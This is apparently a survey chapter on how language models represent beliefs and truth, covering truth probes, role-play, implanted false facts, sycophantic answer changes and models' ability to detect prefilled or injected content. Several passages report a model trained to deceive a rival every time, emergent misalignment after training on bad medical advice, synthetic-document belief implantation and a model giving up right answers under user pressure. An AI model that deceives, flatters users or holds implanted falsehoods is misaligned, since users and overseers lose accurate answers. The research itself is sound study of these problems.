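A text can describe something other than present reality without mentioning anyone's belief. It can say that a cup is green in a painting, was blue yesterday, or would be white if things were different. Linguists often analyse these cases separately, but Gilles Fauconnier treated them all as "mental spaces" that a speaker opens and fills. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) tested whether models use one router for all of them.

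Researchers trained a router on one type of text, such as "If things were different, the flower would be white", and applied it unchanged to the others, including beliefs and statements about yesterday. On a scale where 0 is the effect of a random subspace and 1 is the router's effect on its own type, it scored 0.73 in Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 in Pythia-2.8b and 0.71 in Falcon3-3B. The researchers had decided beforehand that a score of 0.7 would count as a shared mechanism. Qwen and Falcon3 barely reached that threshold, and some of their repeated runs fell below it. Routers trained on text about paintings transferred least well.

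Because the router is this general, it seems less like a representation of Anna's belief. Each of these texts has one real colour and one alternative, so a general switch to the alternative would work whether the text is about a belief, a painting or the previous day. The researchers say it is still unknown whether two departures from reality in the same text would have separate routers.

Nested contexts give some evidence that routers can be more specific. When a text gives both what Alice believes now and what she used to believe, each belief has its own router, and neither affects the answer about the other, though the colours still share a slot. The same pattern appears with a painting within a belief, a painting of a photograph and a photograph of a painting. But these tests, too, compare one context with a default. In an appendix to the paper on belief, Steele and colleagues ran a better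 test, using texts with three colours to separate what a character believes from what someone else thinks that character believes. The two had separate routers with no effect on each other, though the researchers could run this test on only one model.

The models did badly on questions about what someone might believe. When a prompt said that someone believes the cup is red but might believe it is blue, the models often answered "red" when asked for the possible belief.

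### Compared with a symbolic belief space

The combination of a slot and a router partly resembles SNePS, which uses a single node for each proposition, no matter who believes it. Similarly, the language models use the same slot for a believed colour and a real one, and the router determines which colour they give as the answer.

SNePS, however, keeps its record even when nobody is querying it, whereas the models seem to reconstruct the distinction from the text each time. Steele and colleagues gave small models texts about two objects, each with a real and a painted colour, and trained probes to read the colours at a later mention of one object. The probes read that object's own colours only 7 to 9 percentage points better than the other object's, and this difference almost disappeared after about 16 sentences of filler. Large models could still answer questions about the real and painted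 colours of eight objects without mixing them up, so reconstruction can be reliable while the text is available. If an agent's software removes the words "Anna believes" from the context and keeps only "the bridge is closed", the model cannot reconstruct who holds the belief.

Martins and Shapiro's program could also reason within a belief space, using Stu's assumptions to infer when he thought the meeting should be. Most of the experiments on slots only ask for a colour that the text states. In one exception, Steele and colleagues gave models a rule that assigns blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. In Qwen2.5-3B, changing the subspace that controls the reported colour always changed the colour the model named and never changed the person it chose. Changing another subspace always changed the person and changed the colour 32% of the time. In Falcon3, changing the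 reported colour also changed the person about half the time. The texts contained no beliefs, but the results show that changing what a model reports may not change what it infers. Testing whether a model can reason within Anna's view would require applying a similar rule to the colour she mistakenly believes an object to be.

None of these experiments tests the case of John and the editor of *Byte* either. To match Rapaport and Shapiro's network, a model would have to represent John's belief about the editor without turning it into a belief John has about himself.

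#### Beliefs about beliefs

ViewGen could build a viewpoint inside another viewpoint to any depth. In language models, looking things up again for each question starts to fail when viewpoints are nested this way. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies questions such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. If all four watched someone move the cake and knew the others were watching, that one event settles the question, however many names it contains. The researchers therefore wrote stories in which each additional name changes which event determines the answer.

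When they answered directly, four frontier models averaged 73.5% on questions with one name and 20.0% on questions with four. With extended reasoning, they averaged 60.5% on questions with four. Human participants who couldn't reread the stories got about 9% of the questions with four or five names right. The deepest of these questions go far beyond what ordinary conversation requires, if Lee was right that recorded dialogues never needed more than two levels.

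On questions with four names, 75% of the wrong answers from Gemma 4 31B and 50% of those from Qwen3-32B were correct answers to a shorter question, such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks the cake is. The researchers then blocked the models' attention to particular paragraphs. When a model had answered correctly, hiding the paragraph with the decisive event made its answer far less probable. When it had answered the shorter question, the paragraph that mattered most was usually the one that settled that question (81% of cases in one model and 90% in the other), so the models were retrieving real evidence but for the wrong person's perspective.

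HopTrace, a method from You et al., got better results by moving the record outside the model. A language model converts the story once into a record of events, each marked with who witnessed it and who knew that they did. An ordinary program then searches the record separately for each step in the chain of names. With extended reasoning for the conversion, accuracy on questions with four names rose from 60.5% to 83.2%. On a set of 90 questions, the program scored 73.1% with records written by models and 100% with correct records, so its errors came from the records.

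### Reality in the text and reality from training

In the experiments on slots and routers, "reality" is only what the text presents as real. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents experiments in which the facts come from training. An AI system, also called Mechanist, designed and ran them. In one example, a text says that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, but it is actually in New Jersey. The model has to answer both where James thinks the final is and where it really is.

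In Pythia-1B, switching off one attention head in layer 4 reduced accuracy on questions about the other person's belief from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on the facts fell only from 78% to 71%. Switching off a group of heads in later layers reduced accuracy on the facts from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on the other person's belief to 100%. Neither change had much effect on the model's general ability to predict text. Separate heads therefore help the model answer questions about the belief and questions about the facts.

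The rise to 100% suggests that the model may simply copy Los Angeles, the only city the example offers as an answer, without recording what James believes. The later heads would then be needed to stop the copied city from replacing the one learned in training. Pythia-1B's development fits this explanation, since it could report the other person's belief early in training but learned to keep the fact separate from that belief later and more gradually. Adding a second person who believes that the final is in Dallas would help test the explanation, because the model could no longer find James's answer by copying the only city in the text.

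## Whether a language model has a belief of its own to keep apart

Suppose a text says that James expects the World Cup final in Los Angeles, and a model still answers that it is in New Jersey. This answer alone does not show that the model has a belief of its own, because the model may only have learned that "New Jersey" tends to follow such questions. A chat model told to play James would probably say Los Angeles. To contrast the model's belief with James's, we need evidence that the model rates the claim about New Jersey as true, and that it still does so when speaking for someone else.

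In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) say such a rating would be an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false, or as more or less likely, and that the model uses with other information to work out what to write. They look inside the model because the usual ways of finding out what people believe don't carry over. For example, someone who would rather win a dollar if P is true than if Q is true probably thinks P is more likely, but this test doesn't work on a language model because it can't collect the dollar.

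Some critics hold that a system trained only to predict text can't have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the system achieves it. Natural selection rewards reproduction, yet people evolved to track the truth about many things. The reply shows that a text predictor could have beliefs, but Herrmann and Levinstein accept that language models may turn out to have none.

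### Four standards for a belief

Accuracy requires the tag to be right about most of the claims we expect a model to know, such as that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. Researchers can check this only on settled questions, where many other properties, such as being easy to verify online, coincide with truth. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that were highly accurate on a set of statements with no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

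Coherence requires a model's tags to be consistent with each other. If a model tags "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" as true, it should tag the negation as false, and it should give "the cup is to the right of the dog" the same tag as "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can test this without knowing the answers. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way is either odd or even, so a model shouldn't tag both claims as true. But a tag for what most Westerners believe could also be coherent.

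Uniformity requires the same tag to work for cities, numbers and people. Herrmann and Levinstein include it because researchers want to read a model's beliefs on subjects where they don't know the answer themselves. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that models have a general direction that separates true from false across many domains, as well as directions that work only in particular domains.

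Use requires the tag to affect what the model writes. Suppose a user is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using the tag. Other cases are harder to interpret, because a model that aims to deceive also benefits from true beliefs but uses them to give quite different answers. In experiments reported in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, domain-specific directions changed behaviour more effectively than general ones. One explanation it offers is that the general direction is a combination of the specific ones, so a probe can find it even though only the specific ones affect the output.

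All four standards come in degrees, and none of them determines whose belief the tag represents. A model's record of the beliefs of a well-informed detective in a novel could be accurate, coherent and uniform, and the model would use it to write her lines. For a belief to be the model's own, it should also stay the same when a text or a role calls for a different answer.

### How researchers build a truth probe

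Researchers train a truth probe on the activations at the last token of short statements that people have labelled true or false. The simplest method finds the probe's direction by subtracting one average from another:

w = average activations for true statements − average activations for false statements

The probe's score for a new statement with activations h is then σ(w · h), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

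*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) checked that this direction comes from the model's training and not from fitting the probe. Four kinds of probe had AUCs at or near chance (0.50 to 0.58) on a Llama model with random parameters, and all four reached 1.0 with the trained parameters.

Bao and colleagues also reran the negation test, training probes on affirmative statements and testing them on negated ones. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four in two mid-sized models, and succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They conclude that the earlier failures came more from the models than from the probes, because weaker models represent truth differently in affirmative and negated sentences. The trend supports this, but they counted any AUC above 0.5 as a success, so some successes may be weak.

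### The probe that learned Alice's opinion

Labels limit a probe to questions that people can already answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) proposed a way to do without them, called contrast-consistent search. It turns each question into two texts, one ending in "yes" and the other in "no", and trains a probe to give them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that make this sum small:

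(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second stops the probe from assigning every statement a probability of 0.5. The idea was that few properties other than truth would meet both conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that every yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies these conditions. For example, if a probe gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 to questions with an even number of letters, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 to all others, both terms are zero. The method therefore tests only whether a probe's answers are coherent, which isn't enough to show that the probe tracks truth.

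The proof does not show which property a probe will learn in practice, so Farquhar and colleagues tested probes on film reviews with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The probes normally learned whether a review was positive. When the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many probes learned to detect the added word. In a more realistic version, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. The probes then predicted her opinion accurately but did badly on the reviews.

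The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and ended "I think it is", so her opinion was a plausible continuation. A model trained to follow instructions showed a similarly clear effect only with a much more emphatic prompt. But someone who didn't know what was in the prompts would have mistaken Alice's opinion for the model's knowledge.

### Truth, the expected answer and the text

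Labels prevent this mistake only if they separate truth from everything else that might produce the same pattern. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how labels can fail to do this. In a simple game, the prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1, and the model should tell an ally the value and a rival the opposite. After training by reward, a Gemma model deceived the rival every time.

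A probe trained to read the true value from conversations with the ally scored an AUC of 0.006 on conversations with the rival. With the ally, the true value and the expected answer are always the same, so the probe could have learned either one. With the rival they are opposites, so an AUC of 0.006 for the true value is an AUC of 0.994 for the expected answer. The low score therefore does not show that the model hid the truth or stopped representing it. When Jayabahu trained a probe on both kinds of conversation, it read the true value perfectly. But this probe had about twice as many examples and may have read a copy of the value in the prompt, so the result does not show that the model held a belief about the value.

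The same ambiguity affects ordinary truth datasets, in which the true statements are also the ones a helpful assistant would assert. It can also be unclear whether a probe reads what the model learned in training or what the current text implies. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) gave models pairs of statements about a picture they couldn't see, such as "Four children are playing in some water" and "The children are wet". The models can't have learned about this picture in training, so if the probe rates the second statement higher after the first, it is reading what follows from the text.

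The probes generally responded to a relevant first statement, but often also to one that should have made no difference. Schouten and colleagues then moved the first statement's activations along the truth direction, and the results suggest that this changed the rating of the second. This is evidence that the model uses the direction in its inference. It doesn't show that the rating is the model's own belief, because a reader who believed none of the text could draw the same inference.

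### Playing a character who is wrong

Role-play separates truth from the expected answer, because a model playing Darwin should assert claims now known to be false. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used 15 personas, comprising ten historical figures and five general types such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, a language model wrote 120 false claims that the persona would have believed, such as Darwin's belief that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. They compared these with 120 false claims on matched topics that the persona would have rejected.

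They put the models into character in four ways:

- **Prompting:** a description of the person, their era and the limits of their knowledge.
- **Examples:** up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life, without the name.
- **Persona fine-tuning:** training on 300 answers written in character.
- **Character training:** training the model to prefer in-character answers to its usual ones, based on a written account of the character's voice and outlook, and then on self-descriptions written as the character.

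For comparison, they tested emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad examples from one narrow area (here, bad medical advice) makes it misbehave much more broadly.

The models took on the roles. Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as the character in every test after prompting and in 98.4% after persona fine-tuning, although 32 examples achieved only 50.4%. To measure whether the model also came to rate the character's false beliefs as true, Sturgeon and colleagues used truth probes, scaled so that 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. They also inserted a false claim as the model's own earlier answer, objected "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recorded whether the model defended it. A separate test asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. These are the results for the three kinds of training on Llama 3.3 70B:

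| Training | Probe shift | Claims defended | Follow-up answers consistent with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After persona fine-tuning, the claims the character would have believed scored 0.43, still nearer to false than true. The model often withdrew a claim while staying in character. It defended claims that were both true and acceptable to the character 64.9% of the time, but defended false claims the character would have rejected only 0.5% of the time. So the role affected which false claims the model defended, but whether a claim was true mattered much more.

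The probe shifts in the table are not quite comparable. The figure for persona fine-tuning is the change in the score of claims the character believed. The figure for character training is that change minus the change for matched falsehoods, and it comes from layer 30, where a probe trained on plain sentences did no better than chance on sentences in chat format. At layer 56, where the probe worked well, the character training figure is +0.201, and the equivalent for persona fine-tuning is about −0.03. The figure for emergent misalignment is also from layer 56, but it covers claims that deny atrocities or praise the people responsible. The order of the three methods is therefore more reliable than the sizes of the differences between them.

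#### Why character training changed behaviour more than the probe

Character training made the model defend its claims about as often as emergent misalignment did, but the shift in the probe was smaller. One likely reason is that the training rewards in-character answers, which a model can learn to give by defending whatever the character would defend, without having to rate the claims as true. The character description was also still in the prompt when the researchers challenged the model. The researchers suggest that historical characters are already available to the model as roles, whereas emergent misalignment changes how it connects harm, authority and truth more generally. They did not test this hypothesis directly.

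But character training changed more than the model's outward behavior. After training, the model was 37.5 percentage points more likely to deny modern facts that the character's era rejected, and a probe retrained on the new model also rated those facts lower.

The size of the probe shift also depends on how it is measured. After character training, the truth direction had a cosine similarity of 0.40 with the original, compared with 0.82 after persona fine-tuning (1 would mean no rotation). At layer 56, the shift was +0.201 with a retrained probe, +0.04 with the original probe, and +0.39 with the original direction and a new scale. Jayabahu found an extreme case. Two probes, one retrained for a particular prompt and one kept from a reference prompt, were both perfect on conversations with the ally, but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with the rival. This doubt applies less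 to emergent misalignment, because the original probe showed an even larger shift there than the retrained one did.

The 56% figure for emergent misalignment covers 13 kinds of claim. The model defended false statements at high rates in all of them, including ordinary facts on which the probe hardly moved. It defended true statements only 35% of the time, so it wasn't simply refusing to back down. But its defence of a particular claim was poor evidence that it rated that claim as true.

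### Implanted facts

Developers can also try to directly change what a model believes. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared three methods of implanting 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. They described the fact in a persuasive prompt, edited the model's parameters with AlphaEdit, or trained the model on about 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that took the fact for granted.

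A model that really believes that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F should not only repeat the claim but also use that temperature in code for a smart oven and allow for hotter ovens when it estimates a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompting and training on the invented documents both produced this behavior for most facts, but editing did not. When the researchers told the models that they had learned something false and should reason from first principles, the prompted models mostly went back to the true fact, while the models trained on documents mostly kept the false one. The models trained on documents also kept it through four rounds of debate with another model, and longer reasoning made little difference.

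These implanted beliefs did not hold in every task. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked what was wrong with a text that stated it. An agent that endorses a claim in one task and rejects it in another only partly meets the standard of use.

Ordinary truth probes rated most facts implanted by prompts or documents as true, and the facts they replaced as false. In a harder test, Slocum and colleagues put 20 false and 20 true facts into a smaller Llama model and trained probes to separate the false ones from genuine knowledge. These probes caught most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five plausible ones about earlier events. A linear probe can therefore fail to distinguish a belief implanted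 by training from the model's other beliefs if nothing the model learned before strongly contradicts it.

### What happens when the user disagrees

A belief of the model's own should also withstand a user who merely disagrees. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, asked Qwen2.5-7B 200 trivia questions, of which it got 119 right, and then varied only the user's next message:

| The user's message | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong |
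|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 |
| Says the answer is correct | 2 | 8 |
| Says it is wrong, with no alternative | 12 | 71 |
| States the right answer, with no criticism | 57 | 10 |
| Says it is wrong and states the right answer | 65 | 15 |
| States a wrong answer, with no criticism | 1 | 77 |
| Says it is wrong and states a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

An alternative answer from the user has a large effect even when the user doesn't criticise the model's first answer. The model corrected 70% of its errors when the user simply stated a right answer, and gave up 65% of its correct answers when the user simply stated a wrong one. When the user also criticised the first answer, these rates were 80% and 25%, so the model was more selective when the user openly disagreed. When the user objected without offering an alternative, the model rarely corrected an error but gave up many correct answers.

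The 81 errors that remained when the question was repeated behaved like settled beliefs until someone supplied the right answer. Starting a new chat corrected none of them, but stating the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording.

Tran also trained a probe to tell right first answers from wrong ones, then kept it fixed for the rest of the conversation. On the 81 errors that the model repeated, the probe's score rose by 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rose by 0.64 when a correction led the model to the right answer, and fell when the user talked the model out of a right answer. So after the first turn, the probe tracked whether the model kept or improved its answer more than whether the answer was true. On questions the probe had not seen in training, the rise on repeated errors was still 0.32 in this model, and 0.20 in Llama-3-8B. The rise was not reliable in four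 other models.

Tran got a different result by asking the model directly to choose whether its current answer was true or false and recording the probability of "true". When criticism and a wrong alternative made the model give up a right answer, this probability fell by 0.845 on average, so afterwards it can't have averaged more than 0.155. In these cases the model gave an answer that it rated as probably false, which is closer to reporting the user's view than to endorsing it. Being contradicted may explain part of the fall, but there was no overall fall when the user contradicted the model with the right answer.

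*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found that chat training moves a model's representation of sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, further from its representation of other falsehoods. A probe trained on plain facts may therefore not reliably show what a model endorses when it tells a sycophantic lie.

### Do truth probes measure likelihood or coherence?

Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track how likely a statement is to appear in text, or how well it fits with other statements. If so, a high score would be weak evidence of what the model believes.

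Their own data count against the simplest version of the likelihood reading. Claims about the aether once filled textbooks, but before any role-play the probe rated claims of this kind at −1.10 on its original scale, where lower means less true. That is slightly below the matched falsehoods (−0.97) and far below truths that the same era accepted (+0.41). A separate probe identified with 95.2% accuracy which falsehoods the character would have believed, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction. The model's activations therefore distinguish what Darwin would say from what is true. However, two unrelated directions in so large a space are usually close to perpendicular, and nobody intervened on the second probe's direction to see what it does.

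In Tran's conversations, changes in the probe's score on repeated errors were only weakly correlated with changes in the answer's likelihood (rank correlations from −0.09 to 0.27). Success on negated sentences is also evidence against the view that a probe measures likelihood, since people seldom write that Kampala is not the capital of Kenya.

Other evidence suggests that some probes respond to how ordinary a statement seems. When Slocum and colleagues broke one of their probes trained to detect implanted falsehoods into components, some responded to hypothetical scenarios and to "normalness". The invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have detected some falsehoods by their tone.

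Coherence is harder to rule out, because a claim that fits with everything else a model has learned is very close to what we would call one of its beliefs. The two differ when a prompt contradicts what the model learned in training, as it did for the prompted models in the experiments of Slocum and colleagues. The ordinary probe rated the false fact as true, in agreement with the prompt, but under questioning the models often went back to what they had learned. They may partly have been obeying a new instruction in place of the old one. Even so, the answer they went back to is a better candidate for the model's own belief than the claim the probe rated as true. Researchers could test whether any probe can detect that belief by training one on prompts that support false claims and contradict true ones, so that agreement with the text no longer matches truth. They could then push the activations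 along the probe's direction and check whether the model changes the answer it gives under questioning.

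## Whether a language model can tell its own words from other people's

When a user persuades a model to abandon a correct answer, the conversation contains both the model's answer and the user's. To explain later why its answer changed, the model has to identify which one it gave first. An agent likewise has to identify the source of "the bridge is closed" when the sentence appears twenty turns back in its context. The sentence is evidence about the bridge if Anna said it, but if the model guessed it, citing it as evidence would use the guess to support itself. Truth maintenance systems exclude such circular support.

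### Stored labels and inferred sources

A truth maintenance system can look up where a premise came from because the solver recorded it. Human memory seems to work differently. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out a framework for how people work out where their memories came from. *Monitoring what is real* (Garrison, Bond and colleagues, 2017) summarises the framework's central claim that memories carry no labels that directly specify their source. People infer the source from features of the memory, such as sights and sounds, time and place, and traces of the mental work of thinking something up. Someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no images will probably attribute it to the radio.

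Garrison and colleagues tested 45 people with familiar word pairs, such as Laurel and Hardy. Participants either received the whole pair or received only the first word and imagined the second. Later they saw or heard the first word again and had to say whether they had perceived the second word, imagined it, or whether the pair was new to the experiment. They mistook imagined words for perceived ones more often than the reverse. They were also worse at identifying imagined words when the experiment used spoken words instead of words on a screen. The framework predicts this second result, because participants said each pair aloud or in their heads, and a word in inner speech resembles a heard word more than a printed one. If memory stored a label for each word's source, this resemblance would make no difference.

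People also use plausibility to infer a memory's source. In an example from *Source memory for advertisements*, someone decides that they must have read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the newspaper's politics. *Dissociable effects of schema congruency on item recognition and source memory* suggests that people attach simple tags, such as "expected" or "surprising", to what they experience. This may be a partial exception to the claim that memories have no labels, but such a tag records a reaction to an event, so people still have to infer the source.

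Unlike the participants, a language model has a transcript. As long as the conversation fits in the context, the transcript contains every word, with markers showing whose turn it belongs to. A model that used these markers to identify its own words would resemble a truth maintenance system, while one that judged by how the words read would resemble a person.

### The word-pair test on language models

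In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) gave six open models a similar task. Four were versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 12 or 27 billion parameters. The others were Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, and Llama 4, a larger model that uses only part of its parameters for each token. On half the trials, the model received both words of a pair and had to copy the second. On the other half, it received only the first and had to make up the second. In both cases, it then had to classify the second word as "external" or "internal" and rate its confidence.

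In the first experiment, the models were asked about the source of the words either in the same turn or a few turns later. All six correctly identified 100% of the words they had made up. Their accuracy on supplied words varied much more, and Gemma 3 12B scored only 47.9% when the task was spread over several turns. Because it labelled about half of the supplied words as its own, its perfect score on the words it had made up reflects a bias towards answering "internal" as well as knowledge of the source.

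Some of the errors on supplied words began with miscopying. When Gemma 3 12B did the whole task in one turn, it wrote a different word from the supplied one in 63.2% of trials. The word in its reply was then its own, so "internal" was arguably the right answer. Miscopying doesn't explain all the errors, though, because over several turns the same model miscopied only 10.4% of the supplied words but identified the source of the correctly copied ones only 53.5% of the time.

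In the second experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 pairs before any questions about sources. In half of the conversations, they also received feedback after each answer. The last column of the table is the average of the other two, and guessing would score 50%:

| Condition | Own words | Supplied words | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 38.5% | 76.3% | 57.4% |
| Feedback | 56.7% | 56.5% | 56.6% |
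| All conversations | 47.6% | 66.4% | 57.0% |

After the delay, the models did better on supplied words than on their own. Feedback removed this difference but did not change average accuracy across the six models.

Ranjan and colleagues think the advantage for supplied words fits the source-monitoring framework, in which perceived items carry more perceptual detail. Their own analysis suggests a simpler explanation. They calculated a standard measure of how well someone tells two categories apart, regardless of which answer they favour:

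d′ = z(share of own words called "internal") − z(share of supplied words called "internal")

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A model that calls everything "external" is right about every supplied word, but its d′ is zero. Without feedback, most of the models had a d′ close to zero. One version of Gemma 3 27B called all its own words "external" in 376 of 400 conversations. When people make mistakes, they also tend to call their own words external, but in studies with similar word pairs they distinguish the two sources well above chance.

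Llama 3.3 was the clear exception. Without feedback, it had a d′ of 2.01 after 10 pairs and 1.62 after 20. A d′ of 2 corresponds to about 84% correct if both kinds of error are equally common. With feedback, its d′ after 10 pairs rose to 2.28, but it then tended to be more confident when it was wrong than when it was right.

After 10 pairs with feedback, Gemma 3 12B instead scored below chance, with a d′ of −0.95, equivalent to about 32% correct. Guessing can't make a model wrong this reliably, so it must have had information about the source and attached the wrong answers to it. The experiment doesn't show why feedback had this effect.

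The comparison with people is limited because Garrison's participants had to rely on memory, whereas these models could in principle check each prompt for a second word. Poor performance therefore suggests that a model failed to use text it could still access, assuming the whole conversation fit in its context. Ranjan and colleagues left the context length at the software's default, and if a conversation exceeded that limit, the models may have been answering questions about words they could no longer access. Llama 3.3's results make this unlikely to be the full explanation, at least if the same limit applied to all the models.

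The study covers only two families of models. It includes no models from OpenAI or Anthropic, no Google Gemini models, and none of the strongest Chinese open models, so it can't show how well current frontier models do on this task.

### What record of its writing a model could have

The markers in the transcript don't reveal a prefill because it sits in the model's own turn. To detect one, a model needs some other evidence of whether it wrote the words, and the way models work limits what that evidence could be.

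A model's activations depend only on its parameters and the tokens so far. If someone inserts exactly the words the model would have written, the activations are the same (apart from rounding) as if the model had written them, so nothing inside the model can show who chose the words.

A model's own words and other people's can differ in how well they fit the activations that came before them. Before each word, the model computes what is likely to come next, and the software stores some of the results in a cache, which later steps can read through attention. A model could compare the word that appeared with the word it had been about to write.

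This comparison can only estimate authorship. It will miss an inserted word that matches the model's plan. It can also lead a model to attribute one of its own words to someone else, because software often samples tokens according to their probabilities and occasionally picks an unlikely one.

Psychologists have proposed a similar comparison for human action. In the theory Garrison and colleagues describe, the brain keeps a copy of each motor command and uses it to predict what the movement will feel or sound like. If the prediction matches what the person then feels or hears, they experience the action as their own.

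### Disowning an inserted word

Lindsey tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could tell their own answers from inserted ones. The model saw a sentence and had to name the word that came to mind. Lindsey then replaced its answer with a random word, such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Models typically said, correctly, that it was an accident.

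A model could judge whether it meant to say a word by rereading the preceding sentence and working out what it would have said, or by checking what it computed the first time. To test which it does, Lindsey took a pattern of activations that represents bread and added it to the model's activations at the original sentence, before the inserted answer "bread". Claude Opus 4.1 then often accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason why it had come to mind.

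Lindsey used two controls to narrow down the explanation. Adding any pattern might make a model more agreeable, so the first control added a pattern for an unrelated word to check whether the effect depended on the added concept matching the inserted word. The second control added the bread pattern only at the later question about whether the answer was an accident. This did not have a similar effect, so the pattern has to be present before the inserted word.

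The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and weaker in many of the other models. In Opus 4.1, it peaked slightly more than halfway through the layers. Patterns added about two thirds of the way through, where the model was best at reporting injected concepts directly, didn't produce the effect. Checking an answer against an earlier state therefore seems to be a separate ability from describing that state.

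The experiment shows that the model's judgment of whether a word is its own depends on its state before the word appeared. That state indicates what the model was inclined to say, but not whether the model said it. When Opus 4.1 accepted "bread" as its own, it had neither planned nor written the word.

The added pattern might make the sentence seem related to bread. The state would then not be a plan, and "bread" would be a natural answer no matter who gave it. Lindsey acknowledges a range of possibilities between consulting a finished prediction and consulting the original text, and the result fits several of them.

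### Swapping the stored plan

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) looked for the plan behind a model's answers, mainly in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They gave the model open-ended requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and sampled 50 answers to each. On all eight subjects, the Instruct model chose from far fewer topics than the base model, the version without chat training. The Instruct model seems to largely settle on a topic before it writes the first word.

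The researchers then had the model answer a request and report whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. Each open request had a specific partner, such as "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". They replaced the cached numbers at the user's message with those from the partner request, while leaving the words of the conversation unchanged. This allowed them to produce both kinds of error:

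- **False alarms.** The model answered the open request freely and correctly reported no prefill. After the swap, it reported one. This worked on all eight subjects, though not at every point in the answer where the researchers tried starting the swap.
- **Misses.** The researchers began the model's answer with words such as "Haggis is". On the five subjects where the model reliably noticed, it gave "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99. After the swap, this fell below 0.01 on four subjects and to 0.16 on the fifth.

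The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was finished, just before the model gave its verdict. The model therefore seems to work out who wrote the answer when asked, by comparing the answer with what is cached at the user's message, rather than deciding who wrote each word as it goes along and storing the result. This is closer to the source-monitoring framework than to a truth maintenance system.

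It is less certain that the cached numbers hold an intention, because they also represent what the user asked for. After the swap, the model may process the conversation as if the user had asked about haggis. An answer about pizza would then look inserted because it doesn't answer the question, while "Haggis is" would look natural.

Lindsey's method suggests a way to separate the effect of a plan from the effect of the request. Researchers could leave the open request unchanged and add only the pattern for a particular food. If the model could still report that the user had asked for any food, but now labeled its own answer about pizza a prefill, its judgment would depend on a plan and not just on the request.

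### Traces that a model denies

A past state can serve as a record only if it remains available later. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested this in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. They added the pattern for a concept while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, removed it, and then asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. The words were the same with or without the injection, so the model could get the answer only from its cache.

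The model nearly always said no. Its probability of saying yes was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states, the probability rose to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. Even when the model said no, its middle and later layers carried a clear signal of the injection, which weakened in the last few layers.

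Some of the increase may come from a general tendency to say yes, because an injection also made the model up to 26 percentage points more likely to say yes to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. But the model could also identify to some extent which of nine concepts the researchers had injected, which such a tendency would not explain. The explanatory document improved detection in a larger Qwen model but reduced it in Llama-3.3-70B.

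In a smaller model, the tendency to say yes explains all of the apparent success at detecting injections. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B appeared to detect injections with up to 97% accuracy, but the same injections moved the model just as far towards answering yes when it was asked whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The researchers also asked which of ten sentences contained the injection, a question that a shift towards yes can't help answer. The model was right up to 88% of the time, but only when the injection was in the early layers.

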